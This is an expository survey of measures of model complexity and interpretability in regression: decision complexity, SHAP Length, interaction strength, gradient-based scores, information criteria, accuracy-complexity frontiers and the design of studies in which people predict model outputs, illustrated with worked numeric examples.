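Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* that counts of leaves or coefficients are useful only within one family of models. They propose decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a trained model needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a linear model, this is the number of features, plus one if there is an intercept. For a tree it is the number of nodes, and for a random forest the number of nodes in all its trees. For nearest neighbours it is the number of training cases, and for a neural network the number of connections. They wrote the definition for classifiers, but it also applies to regression. The example formula has a decision complexity of five, counting its four coefficients and the position of the bend.

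The table compares the example with the apartment formula and with a tree that uses that formula's three features and has three questions on every path.

| Count | Example formula | Apartment formula | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coefficients, with intercept | 4 | 4 | does not apply |
| Nodes | does not apply | does not apply | 15 |
| Operations for one prediction | up to 6 | 6 | 3 |
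| Decision complexity | 5 | 4 | 15 |

The tree is simpler than the apartment formula by number of operations but nearly four times as complex by decision complexity. The ranking reverses because Jo and colleagues count all 15 nodes in the tree. Lipton describes two versions of simulatability, and Jo and colleagues' wording suggests the one based on a single prediction, which here needs only three questions and one leaf. Counting every node is still defensible, because nobody knows which path the next case will take.

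The units also differ between model families. A node stands for one comparison, and a coefficient usually stands for a multiplication and an addition. In nearest neighbours, each training case stands for a distance calculation. That calculation takes far longer with fifty features than with two, but the decision complexity is the same. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) has a similar problem. It measures complexity by the number of steps needed to build a model, so one split in a tree counts the same as one nonzero coefficient, and it concedes that the measure is incomplete.

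Billa and colleagues decided that interpretability was not directly comparable across model families, and compared their methods mainly on predictive performance. The 2020 paper *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* does compare families, by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their models, but it covers only models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

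Depth and node counts can only compare trees with other trees, and coefficient counts can only compare linear formulas with each other. Formula size applies more widely, to any model that can be written with the listed tokens. Operation counts and decision complexity can be computed for any family of models, but ranking models by them means assuming that a comparison is as hard for a person as a multiplication or a distance calculation.

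### Features used, interaction strength and the shape of the curves

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) defines three measures that can be computed just by running the model on chosen inputs.

To count the features a model uses, the researcher takes a sample of cases and swaps one feature's value for a different value from the data. If any prediction changes, the model uses that feature. Molnar and colleagues tried this on trees fitted to Boston house prices. With 10 sampled cases, the count was off by 0.28 features on average, and with 500 it was always right. In the example formula, a small sample could miss x₃ if nearly all the cases had x₃ values below 1, where the last term is flat.

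The other two measures require splitting the function into an average prediction, a separate curve for each feature (its accumulated local effect), and a remainder. To draw the curve for x₁, the researcher cuts the range of x₁ into narrow intervals. For the cases in each interval, she moves x₁ from the lower end to the upper end, holds the other features fixed, and averages the change in the prediction. She then adds up these averages from left to right and shifts the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

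Interaction strength is the part of the model that these curves miss:

interaction strength = Σ (prediction − prediction from the curves alone)² ÷ Σ (prediction − average prediction)²

This is 1 minus the R² of the curves as an approximation of the model. It is zero for the example formula because the formula is a sum of one-feature terms.

Main-effect complexity measures how many numbers it takes to describe the curves. The researcher approximates each curve with straight segments, adding more until they account for 95% of its variance, then counts the intercepts and nonzero slopes, leaving out the first intercept. A straight line scores 1. The curve for x₃ is flat and then rises, so it has two intercepts and one nonzero slope and scores 2. The model's score is the average of its features' scores, weighted by the variance of each curve.

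Suppose the three features in the example are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 2. The variances of the curves are then 3, 0.33 and 0.10, and the main-effect complexity is 1.03. The bend barely affects this score because 3x₁ accounts for most of the variation in the predictions. If x₃ ranged from 0 to 10 instead, a single line would fit its curve to within the 5% tolerance, and the score would no longer reflect the bend.

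Small trees can do badly on these measures, as Molnar and colleagues acknowledge. On a superconductor dataset, a depth-two tree with three features had an interaction strength of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a random forest with 81 features. On an abalone dataset, a depth-two tree used only one feature but had a main-effect complexity of 3.0, compared with 1.7 for the forest, because it takes several coefficients to describe a step function. The same tree had an estimated interaction strength of 0.02, although the true value must be zero for a model with one feature, so the estimates contain some error.

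Interaction strength also combines all interactions into one number, whether they involve two features or ten. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts the interacting pairs instead. It also replaces main-effect complexity with the number of non-monotone features, whose effect on the prediction rises over part of their range and falls over another. The example formula has no interacting pairs and no non-monotone features.

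### SHAP Length

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, splits the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, giving each feature a share. A feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to each possible group of the other features. With the same evenly spread features, the example's average prediction is 4.25. For x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.5 and x₃ = 2, the prediction is 7.5, which is 3.25 above the average. SHAP attributes +3 of this difference to x₁, −0.5 to x₂ and +0.75 to x₃.

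*Measuring Model Understandability by means of Shapley Additive Explanations* (Mariotti, Alonso-Moral and Gatt, 2022) turned this into a complexity measure called SHAP Length. *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI* (Mariotti, 2023) outlines it using the "mass" of an explanation and the share of that mass that a partial explanation covers. SHAP Length appears to be the smallest number of features whose shares, ignoring signs, add up to a chosen percentage of the total. Here the total is 4.25, and x₁ and x₃ together make up 88% of it. The length is therefore 2 at a threshold of 80% and 3 at 98%, the threshold in Mariotti's plots.

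The length varies from case to case. With x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1.25, the terms for x₂ and x₃ are at their averages, so all the credit goes to x₁ and the length is 1. Mariotti averages the length over cases and presents the result as roughly proportional to the number of nodes and leaves in trees. This shows agreement with other proxies but provides no evidence about people.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) avoids the threshold by computing the entropy of the shares, −Σ p ln p, where p is each feature's fraction of the total. The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the credit and ln 3, or 1.10, when three features have equal credit. The first case above has an entropy of 0.80.

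Both measures can miss interactions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives the function x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄. SHAP importance ranks x₁ and x₃ as equal, although x₁ acts alone and the effect of x₃ takes longer to describe because it depends on two other features. Mariotti and colleagues offer a companion measure, SHAP Interaction Length, that accounts for interactions.

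SHAP itself is also disputed. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs regression models, including very smooth ones, whose SHAP scores are unsatisfactory by a logic-based definition of explanation. If the scores credit the wrong features, the length of a SHAP explanation is not much use either.

### Imitating the model with a straight line

*Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures how close a neural network is to a linear model. It fits a linear model to the network's predictions, rather than to the real outcomes, and reports the R² between the two models' predictions. An R² of 1 means that the linear model reproduces the network exactly.

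| Dataset | R² of the linear imitation against the network | Network's R² on real outcomes | Imitation's R² on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Concrete strength | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| California housing | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Simulated wave, x sin x | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

On the three real datasets, the imitations were about as accurate as ordinary linear regressions fitted to the outcomes. This is to be expected, because the best linear fit to a good network's predictions should be close to the best linear fit to the data. Eshbaugh concludes that a close imitation of a network is not necessarily as accurate as the network.

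For the example formula, with the same evenly spread features, the score is 0.994. But the linear imitation gives x₃ a slope of 0.5 everywhere, while the real slope is 0 below the bend and 1 above it. A reader who relied on the imitation would have the wrong slope for x₃ over its whole range. The score also doesn't depend on the model's size, so a linear model with 300 terms gets a perfect 1.

### Comparing gradients at different inputs

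Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, start from the idea that a model is flexible if changing its prediction for one case need not change its prediction for another. They take the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters, which is a list of how much the prediction would move if each parameter moved slightly. Their measure, Feature-Similarity Complexity, is

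1 − average of cos²(angle between the gradients at two different inputs)

The score is near 0 if the gradients nearly always point along the same line and near 1 if they are mostly perpendicular.

In the example formula, with the four coefficients adjustable and the bend fixed, the gradient is (1, x₁, x₂, max(0, x₃ − 1)). For an input with all three features at zero, it is (1, 0, 0, 0). If x₃ is 1.5 instead, it is (1, 0, 0, 0.5). The squared cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so this pair contributes 0.2 to the average. The calculation does not use the fitted values 2, 3 and −1. Allerbo and Schön intend this because they want to measure what the model could have fitted, not the function it ended up with.

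They prove several results about how the score behaves:

- It rises strictly with the degree of a polynomial model. Each extra degree multiplies the cosine by another factor smaller than 1, so the gradients become less alike.
- For nearest neighbours it is 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of training cases. With 5 neighbours out of 100 it is 0.96, and with all 100 it is 0.
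- It rises strictly with every split added to a tree. In a tree, the score is the share of pairs of training cases that land in different leaves.
- Averaging several models raises it, unless the models are effectively identical. Elder, by contrast, found that averaging five trees lowered the degrees of freedom per split.

The result for trees holds when someone adds splits to one tree, but the score is not a guide to how hard a tree is to read. Two trees with one question each would be equally easy to read, yet their scores can differ widely. With 100 cases, a tree that separates them into two groups of 50 scores 0.51, while a tree that separates one unusual case from the other 99 scores 0.02.

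A neural network's gradients change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average its score over the training steps, giving more weight to the steps that reduced the error most. Someone who has only the finished network cannot compute this average, but can compute Molnar and colleagues' three quantities, which require only predictions.

### Where the measures break down

Correlated features affect the measures that depend on data. Take the function x₁x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, the accumulated local effects are flat and the interaction strength is 1. With a correlation of ρ it works out as (1 − ρ²)² ÷ (1 + ρ²), which is only 0.02 at a correlation of 0.9. The function has not changed, but in nearly all the data x₁ and x₂ are similar, so the product looks like a sum of two U-shaped curves. Someone who asked what would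 happen if x₁ rose and x₂ stayed put would still run into the interaction. (Islam and colleagues gloss interaction as correlation among features, but this example shows that they are different things.)

SHAP Length has a similar problem. Suppose the model is 3x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the model doesn't use. Some versions of SHAP fill in missing features without regard to the correlation, so x₁ gets all the credit and the length is 1. Other versions use the correlation to estimate x₁ from x₂, so the two features share the credit equally and the length at the 98% threshold is 2.

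Structural counts depend on how someone writes the formula. The example is equal to

y = max(2 + 3x₁ − x₂, 1 + 3x₁ − x₂ + x₃)

which takes 8 operations instead of 6 and has 17 tokens instead of 13. Researchers should simplify before they count. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst use software that rewrites formulas algebraically during the search, though this does not guarantee the shortest version. Molnar and colleagues' measures, SHAP Length and the linear-imitation score are the same for both versions, since the predictions are the same. The gradient measure can change. If all seven coefficients in the longer version are adjustable, the two inputs compared earlier fall on different sides of the "max" and have perpendicular gradients, so that pair contributes 1 instead of 0.2.

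Changing the units of x₁ from metres to millimetres turns 3x₁ into 0.003x₁, which is harder to work out mentally. The structural counts and the measures based on predictions stay the same. The gradient measure changes, but not in a way that reflects the difficulty. In a linear model of price on floor area, for example, a pair of apartments of 50 and 100 square metres contributes 0.1 to the score if area is in hundreds of square metres and 0.0001 if it is in square metres. Least squares gives the same predictions in both cases. Allerbo and Schön state that the score of a polynomial model rises with the spread of its inputs. But for a straight line in one input, the limits they give for very small and very large spreads are both zero, so the score must rise and then fall. Anyone using the measure should put the features on a common scale first.

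None of these measures detects features whose names mean nothing to the reader, although Lipton's decomposability rules such features out. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) selects features partly by how understandable they are. The clinicians who advised on *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016) similarly wanted the model to use the most understandable feature when several were about equally useful, and they preferred features that a person could check by eye.

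The measures differ most for a simple function stored in a large network. A network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a decision complexity of 10,400, the number of its connections. If it reproduced the example formula exactly, it would still have three features, no interaction and a main-effect complexity of 1.03. Decision complexity is relevant to a reader who receives the network itself, while the other measures are relevant to one who receives three curves that an analyst has drawn from it. Because there is no interaction, those curves and the average prediction are enough to work out every prediction.

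Real networks rarely reproduce a formula exactly. A network trained with ten extra, irrelevant features will probably respond very slightly to all of them. Molnar and colleagues' procedure would then count 13 features, because it counts any feature that changes the prediction, however slightly. Counting only features above some threshold of importance would fix this, but the threshold would have to be chosen.

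### Choosing a count for the reader's task

The operation count is the most direct measure for a reader who must calculate predictions by hand. The analyst should simplify the formula first, report the count for a typical case and the worst case, and list the multiplications separately. The example and the apartment formula both take up to six operations, but multiplying 4,000 by 63 is harder than multiplying 3 by 4. Existing practice can suggest a limit. The manual scoring systems for the clock-drawing test had 8 to 15 rules on average, most with one or two features each, so the researchers aimed for models with fewer than 20 features.

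For a reader who looks up values, the relevant count is the number of places to look. For a tree, this is the depth, and the total number of nodes matters much less. For a set of charts, it is the number of features, as long as the interaction strength is close to zero. At an interaction strength of 0.25, the charts miss variation equal to a quarter of the variance in the model's predictions, and the reader can't tell which cases the charts get wrong.

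The useful measures for describing a feature's trend are whether its effect ever changes direction, how many segments its curve needs, and which other features it interacts with. Researchers who study plotted curves also count kinks and visual chunks. Averages over the whole model are a poor substitute. In the example, both the main-effect complexity of 1.03 and the linear-imitation score of 0.994 suggest a straight line, but x₃ makes no difference until it reaches 1.

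## Comparing models on complexity and accuracy together

The shortest candidate formula may predict badly, so an analyst choosing a model has to consider accuracy as well as the number of terms. There are four common ways to do this. She can add a penalty for degrees of freedom to the training error, or subtract a penalty for each term from R². She can limit the number of terms and take the most accurate model within that limit. Or she can postpone the choice and make a shortlist, dropping any model if another is at least as accurate and at least as short, and better on at least one of the two.

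This example compares three invented models of the same 200 cases. The noise variance σ² is 1, and the squared differences between the outcomes and their average add up to 500. Model A is a least squares regression with three terms and an intercept. Models B and C are ridge regressions with 12 and 400 terms.

| Model | Terms | Degrees of freedom | Residual sum of squares (RSS) | Training R² | RSS + 2σ² × df |
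|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 260 | 0.48 | 268 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 220 | 0.56 | 240 |
| C | 400 | 30 | 190 | 0.62 | 250 |

### Penalized criteria

The last column adds 2σ² per degree of freedom to the training error to estimate the total squared error on new outcomes for the same 200 cases. C has the lowest training error, but B has the lowest estimated error on new outcomes.

Mallows's Cp is this total divided by σ², minus the number of cases, which gives 68 for A, 40 for B and 50 for C. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 for each parameter. With normal noise of known variance, and degrees of freedom in place of the parameter count, it ranks models in the same order as Cp. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with the logarithm of the number of cases, which is 5.3 here. The totals become 281, 273 and 349, so B still has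 the lowest, but A's is now well below C's.

Rahmouni (2026) explains in *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models* that AIC and BIC have different aims. AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data. BIC approximates the evidence for each model and, with enough data and under suitable conditions, selects the true model if it is among the candidates. When the two disagree, Rahmouni recommends using the one that matches the question rather than averaging them.

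All three criteria depend on an accurate estimate of the degrees of freedom, and Cp also depends on an accurate estimate of the noise variance, σ². If the analyst estimated σ² at 0.7, C would have a lower Cp than B, 232 against 234. If instead she had found B's 12 terms by searching hundreds of candidates, B might have 16 degrees of freedom rather than 10, and C would again have the lower Cp, 250 against 252.

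Statisticians designed these criteria to estimate predictive quality or choose among models, not to measure readability. For example, if B had 1,000 terms and heavier shrinkage but the same RSS and degrees of freedom, its total would still be 240.

Using a reader-side count, such as the number of leaves, as the parameter count in AIC does not solve this. In a simulation, Rahmouni drew 75 training cases and 75 test cases from a wavy curve in one feature. A tree with eight leaves, each counted as a parameter, had a lower AIC than a polynomial with 16 coefficients (103 against 117). But the polynomial predicted the test cases better, with a root mean squared error of 0.44 against 0.55. Counting only leaves ignores the degrees of freedom used in searching for splits. On different data, Wang and colleagues' eight-leaf trees used about 20 degrees of freedom with one candidate feature. With 20 in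 place of 8, the tree's AIC would be about 127, higher than the polynomial's.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score can use the reader-side count directly:

score = R² − w × number of terms

The weight w is the amount of R² the analyst would give up to have one term fewer.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.480 | 0.559 | 0.580 | C |
| 0.005 | 0.465 | 0.500 | −1.380 | B |
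| 0.01 | 0.450 | 0.440 | −3.380 | A |

The winner depends on the weight w: C wins if w is below about 0.00015, A wins if it is above about 0.009, and B wins in between. Raising w from 0.005 to 0.01 therefore changes the winner from B to A, and an analyst would struggle to justify one value over the other. The score also treats every extra term as equally burdensome, so the penalty for going from 3 terms to 4 is the same as for going from 399 to 400.

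*A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (Margot and Luta, 2020) proposes comparing rule-based models by a weighted sum of predictivity, simplicity and stability. Predictivity measures accuracy, simplicity is based on the total length of the rules, and stability measures how similar the rules are when the algorithm runs on two independent samples. The sum does not use degrees of freedom.

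There appears to be no established interpretability score that subtracts a penalty for degrees of freedom from accuracy or divides accuracy by degrees of freedom. Adjusted R² does correct for degrees of freedom, but statisticians use it to measure fit, and its penalty is weaker than the one in Cp. In the example, adjusted R² is 0.47 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.56 for C, so C ranks highest.

Dividing R² by the degrees of freedom would be a poor way to combine accuracy and complexity in one score. A would score 0.12, B 0.056 and C 0.021. But a 400-term ridge formula, shrunk so heavily that it had three degrees of freedom and an R² of 0.39, would score 0.13, which is higher than the three-term formula's score.

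### Complexity budgets

With a budget, the analyst sets the largest acceptable number of terms and takes the most accurate model within it. A limit of 10 terms gives A, and a limit of 20 gives B. She doesn't have to say what a term is worth in R², and the limit may come from the setting, such as the number of items that fit on a paper form. The drawback is that the cut-off is sharp, so under a limit of 11 terms she would have to reject B however much better it predicted.

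*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) treats interpretability as a constraint of this kind by capping an interpretability penalty. According to the paper, this constraint can make the best model much harder to compute. The paper also argues that there is no reason to expect a single measure of interpretability, since researchers already use different measures of accuracy for different problems. The cap might therefore apply to the number of terms in one application and to tree depth in another.

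A medical example shows how a larger budget can help. In *RegScore*, Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues (2025) predicted blood pressure in the pulmonary artery, which doctors otherwise measure with an invasive procedure. Each formula adds up the weights of the yes-or-no facts that are true of the patient, and the budget limits how many facts a formula can use. The team tested the models on 261 measurements.

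| Model | Mean absolute error, mmHg | Correct diagnoses of pulmonary hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| RegScore, 5 terms | 8.53 | 86.6% |
| RegScore, 50 terms | 7.75 | 88.1% |
| Random forest | 7.61 | 87.1% |

Ten times as many terms reduced the average error by 0.78 mmHg. The forest was slightly more accurate than the 50-term formula on the pressure itself and slightly less accurate on the diagnosis, which depends only on whether the pressure exceeds 25 mmHg. Someone who needs the diagnosis might well settle for five terms, since the forest gets only about one more patient in 200 right. (A neural network that also used heart scans reached an error of 6.88, but it had more information to work with.)

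### The accuracy-complexity frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and complexity and better on one of them. The models that no other candidate dominates form the frontier. An analyst can draw the frontier without setting a weight or a limit, but she still has to choose a model from it.

A, B and C are all on the frontier when accuracy is measured by training R², because each longer formula fits better. C leaves the frontier when accuracy is measured by estimated error for new outcomes, because B has a lower error (240 against 250) and 388 fewer terms. A frontier drawn from training error will nearly always make complexity look worthwhile, so the accuracy axis should show error on new cases.

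Some models on a frontier never have the best weighted score, whatever the weight. Suppose the analyst adds model D, a least squares formula with eight terms, nine degrees of freedom and an RSS of 245. Its R² is 0.51 and its estimated error is 263, so it is more accurate than A and shorter than B. D beats A on the weighted score only if the weight is below 0.006, and beats B only if the weight is above 0.0125. No weight satisfies both conditions, yet D is the best choice for a budget of 8 to 11 terms. *The Price of Interpretability* acknowledges that its method has this limitation, because it traces the frontier by minimizing a weighted sum and so misses any part that is not convex. Solving the problem once for each budget finds those models too.

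The frontier also depends on how the analyst measures complexity. Rahmouni fitted the same 16-coefficient polynomial by least squares and by ridge regression, and the test errors were 0.44 and 0.70, respectively. If complexity is the number of coefficients, the two versions are equally complex, and the least squares version dominates because its error is lower. If complexity is degrees of freedom, neither dominates, because the ridge version is less accurate but has only 5 degrees of freedom, compared with 16 for least squares. Other researchers have used estimates of cognitive load, or measured how well language models can read the regression model.

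The interpretability axis in *The Price of Interpretability* already includes some accuracy. The paper's measure assumes that someone introduces a linear formula one coefficient at a time, and it adds up the errors of the partial formulas. In one example, the formula for a child's age is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both features standardized, and its mean squared error is 0.25. Starting with height gives a partial formula with an error of 1.13. Starting with weight gives an error of 4.74, because the partial formula predicts that heavier children are younger. Counting coefficients gives two for either order. A sensible first step plausibly helps the reader, but the paper doesn't test this on people. The measure also makes the frontier harder to interpret, because a change that improves accuracy can improve the interpretability score too.

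### Whether accuracy has to be paid for

Researchers disagree about whether a readable model must be less accurate. On training data, the best formula with at most 12 terms fits at least as well as the best with at most three, because the three-term formula is one of the options. On new data, limiting the number of terms may not reduce accuracy, as B's lead over C shows. How much accuracy the limit sacrifices in practice is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on the data and the models compared.

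*The Price of Interpretability* gives an example where an interpretable model lost very little accuracy. The researchers started with a formula that predicted the average test scores of California schools from the share of pupils who qualified for reduced-price lunches. Its mean squared error was 0.122, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. They added district income, adjusted the coefficient on lunches, and then added the share of pupils learning English and the spending per pupil. The resulting four-feature formula had an error of 0.097, compared with 0.095 for the best linear formula using all ten features.

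In the largest recent comparison, a January 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues ran nine regression methods on 137 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, a neural-network version of the additive model, and polynomial regression with a lasso penalty came next. Ordinary linear regression, the lasso, trees and nearest neighbours were in the bottom group.

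Only some of these results support a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. The polynomial formulas were more accurate than the plain linear ones but had many more terms. The lasso, however, used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression with no significant difference in accuracy. Symbolic regression, which had to produce short formulas, was not significantly different from the boosting machines in R², though its relative accuracy fell on larger datasets, where its formulas stayed very short. The researchers ruled out lack of training time as the main cause and suspected that the method penalized length too strictly, so the short formulas probably did reduce accuracy on those datasets.

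The benchmark includes no opaque models such as random forests, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model instead. Its "interpretability tax" refers to training time. The more expressive methods took 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simpler ones, and methods that search for especially sparse or smooth models were also slow.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that a simple and accurate model often exists. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) study the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the best. If many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is more likely to be simple. Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. A random sample of 526 will include at least one good model more than 99% of the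 time. Simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, as the researchers say, but simple models may be spread widely enough among the complex ones for the argument to hold.

Their main theorem takes a simple class of models inside a complex one and assumes that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with high probability, the best simple model's training error is at most the best complex model's true error, plus γ, plus an allowance for chance. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.04. The analyst can't check the assumption, because it depends on error over the whole population.

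Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for an indirect sign of a large Rashomon set. They ran five algorithms on 38 classification datasets and estimated the share of depth-seven trees that were in the Rashomon set. Where this share was largest, all five algorithms, including the simpler logistic regression and single tree, had training accuracy within about 5 percentage points of one another. Even the largest shares were only around 10⁻³⁷ of one per cent, so a large Rashomon set is large only relative to others. The practical advice is to run several standard methods first. If they perform about equally well, a search for a simpler model is more likely to succeed.

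This advice probably carries over to regression. However, the researchers prove that for ridge regression, the volume of the Rashomon set depends on the features and not on the outcomes. The same table of apartments would give the same volume whether the outcome depends on one feature or on all of them, so the volume alone can't show whether a short formula would be accurate enough.

A follow-up, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), connects the argument to noisy data. On 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the trees or linear models became more complex. The paper concludes that an analyst who suspects noise in the data can expect simpler models to do well, even without knowing how much noise there is.

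These comparisons assume that short formulas and small trees are easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured understanding as well as accuracy in two studies of 168 participants each. One study was about students at risk of failing, and its participants worked in education. The other was about whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, and its participants worked in real estate. Each participant saw one opaque model, a random forest with or without a SHAP explanation, and one model that researchers usually call interpretable, either a linear formula or a tree. Participants tried to predict each model's output for one case and to name the model's most important feature.

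The researchers found no significant difference between the opaque and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable ones more confusing. The best models of each kind differed in overall accuracy by only about 0.01 or less. The researchers concluded that there was no simple trade-off in either direction.

The study is weaker evidence about regression than it first appears. Both models predicted a yes-or-no outcome, so participants could be right half the time by guessing. Each person did each task only once per model, and a non-significant result from so little data does not show that the models were equally easy to understand. Everyone also saw a list of the model's most important features, so even the "opaque" forest came with some explanation.

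The study's one large accuracy gap comes from a model that participants never saw. Among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, XGBoost, a method that builds trees in sequence, had the best precision of the opaque models at 0.85, while the best interpretable model had 0.78. The random forest that participants did see had a precision of 0.78, the same as the tree.

The loss of accuracy from making a model interpretable can also look small because only part of the model is readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, start from a large network already trained on many other tables of data. They replace its last step with a weighted average of the training outcomes, so a user can see which training cases influenced a prediction and by how much. On 55 classification datasets, the new version performed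 about as well as existing networks of this type. However, the network still determines which cases count as similar, and that part is as hard to follow as before.

### Reporting accuracy, complexity and uncertainty

Rahmouni argues against combining fit, complexity and residual uncertainty (the variation in the outcome that remains after fitting) into one number, because the scaling would be arbitrary and some of these quantities are better when high and others when low. The alternative is to report each one separately.

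Two trees from Rahmouni's simulation show why this helps. One had eight leaves and the other had 75, one for each training case. Their test errors were almost identical, at 0.5519 and 0.5523, so reporting test error alone would have made the trees look interchangeable. On the training cases, the small tree's error was 0.43, fairly close to the true noise level of 0.5. The large tree's was zero, so anyone who used its training errors to estimate the noise would find none.

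Rahmouni's complexity cost mainly measures how flexibly a procedure follows the data. A report on interpretability also needs a count of what a reader has to work through, in a separate column from the degrees of freedom. The report should state what the count includes, what task it is meant to reflect, and whether the degrees of freedom account for any search for features.

The analyst should measure accuracy on new cases and report a margin of error for the difference between models. Suppose the true mean squared errors of B and C are 1.20 and 1.25, the estimates from the table divided by 200, and she tests both models on 200 new cases. If the models' errors are normal and share only the noise in the outcomes, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.10, so C could easily score better than B in her test. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take about 3,200 new cases.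 With only 200, she should report that B and C are too close to separate on accuracy, and the main reason to choose B is its much shorter formula.

The number of terms in a finished formula is exact, but it may change when the analyst refits the model to another sample. The lasso might keep 12 terms in one sample and 9 or 16 in another, and the terms themselves may differ. The analyst can refit the model to resampled data and report the range of counts and how much the terms overlap. Margot and Luta measure overlap between sets of rules with the Dice-Sorensen index, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. For two 12-term formulas with nine terms in common, the index is 18/24, or 0.75.

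Degrees of freedom estimated by perturbing the outcomes also vary from run to run, so they need a margin of error too.

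## Designing a study in which people predict the model's output

A prediction study measures simulatability by showing people a model, or part of one, and recording how well they predict its output. The same formula can look easy or hard to simulate depending on the question asked, the test inputs and the scoring.

### What to ask participants

Researchers have used four main tasks. The examples below use the apartment formula, which gives $310,000 for a 60-square-metre apartment that has one bathroom and is five minutes from the station.

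| Task | Example question | What the participant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | What price does the model give this apartment? | The intercept and every coefficient |
| Predict a change | How would the price change if the walk took 15 minutes? | One coefficient |
| Reach a target | What floor area would bring the price to $350,000? | One coefficient, used in reverse |
| Redraw from memory | How does the price vary with the length of the walk? | The remembered shape of the effect |

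When one input changes, it is easy to work out the change in output from a linear formula. With a tree, the participant has to check whether the new value crosses a cut-off, and perhaps follow a new path. Participants could therefore predict changes better with a linear formula but predict the output itself better with a tree.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested forward and counterfactual simulation separately. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case, once without an explanation of the original output and once with it.

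Participants in both tests saw no explanation of the case they had to predict, because the explanation could reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model around one case, and its display includes the predicted output.

The two tests favoured different methods. Explanations based on a similar stored example raised people's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points in the counterfactual test and lowered it by 2.6 points in the forward test. Both estimates have margins of error of about 9 points, so part of the difference may be due to chance. The study also used classifiers of film reviews and incomes rather than regression models.

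For a regression model, the researcher can ask participants to predict either the direction of a change in the output or its size. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, changed one feature at a time and asked only whether a score would go up or down. A participant can get half of these questions right on average by guessing, and all of them by knowing only the sign of each coefficient. Asking how much the score would change also tests whether participants know the size of the feature's effect.

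*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared simulation questions with counterfactual questions about sets of if-then rules. Participants took about 9 to 21 seconds longer on the counterfactual questions and got more of them wrong, and the gap was clear in five of six experiments. Linear formulas might well show the opposite pattern, because changing one feature involves only one coefficient.

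Asking people to reach a target output is less common in studies of regression models. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this task on models that generate images and curves. Participants adjusted the inputs and watched the output change as they tried to match a target. On artificial data, this task distinguished understandable models from entangled ones more reliably than a simpler task in which people guessed the value of one hidden input. But people can also reach a target by trial and error, so the researcher should record the time and number of adjustments they take, as well as whether they succeed.

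Studies of additive models have asked people to redraw curves from memory, which also tests recall.

### What to compare

The cleanest comparison keeps the predictions the same and changes only what people see of the model, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. Differences in simulation error then come from the display or from chance. But the models must agree on every test input, and a tree and a linear formula rarely do.

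Comparing models with different outputs takes more care, because one model's outputs may be easier to guess than another's. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) fitted trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks to the same artificial datasets, which were simple enough for every model to classify perfectly. They chose inputs so that half the correct answers were "yes" and half of the small changes to the inputs altered the answer. Guessing would therefore score 50% for every model. In a regression study, the researcher can choose test inputs for which the models' outputs have a similar average and spread.

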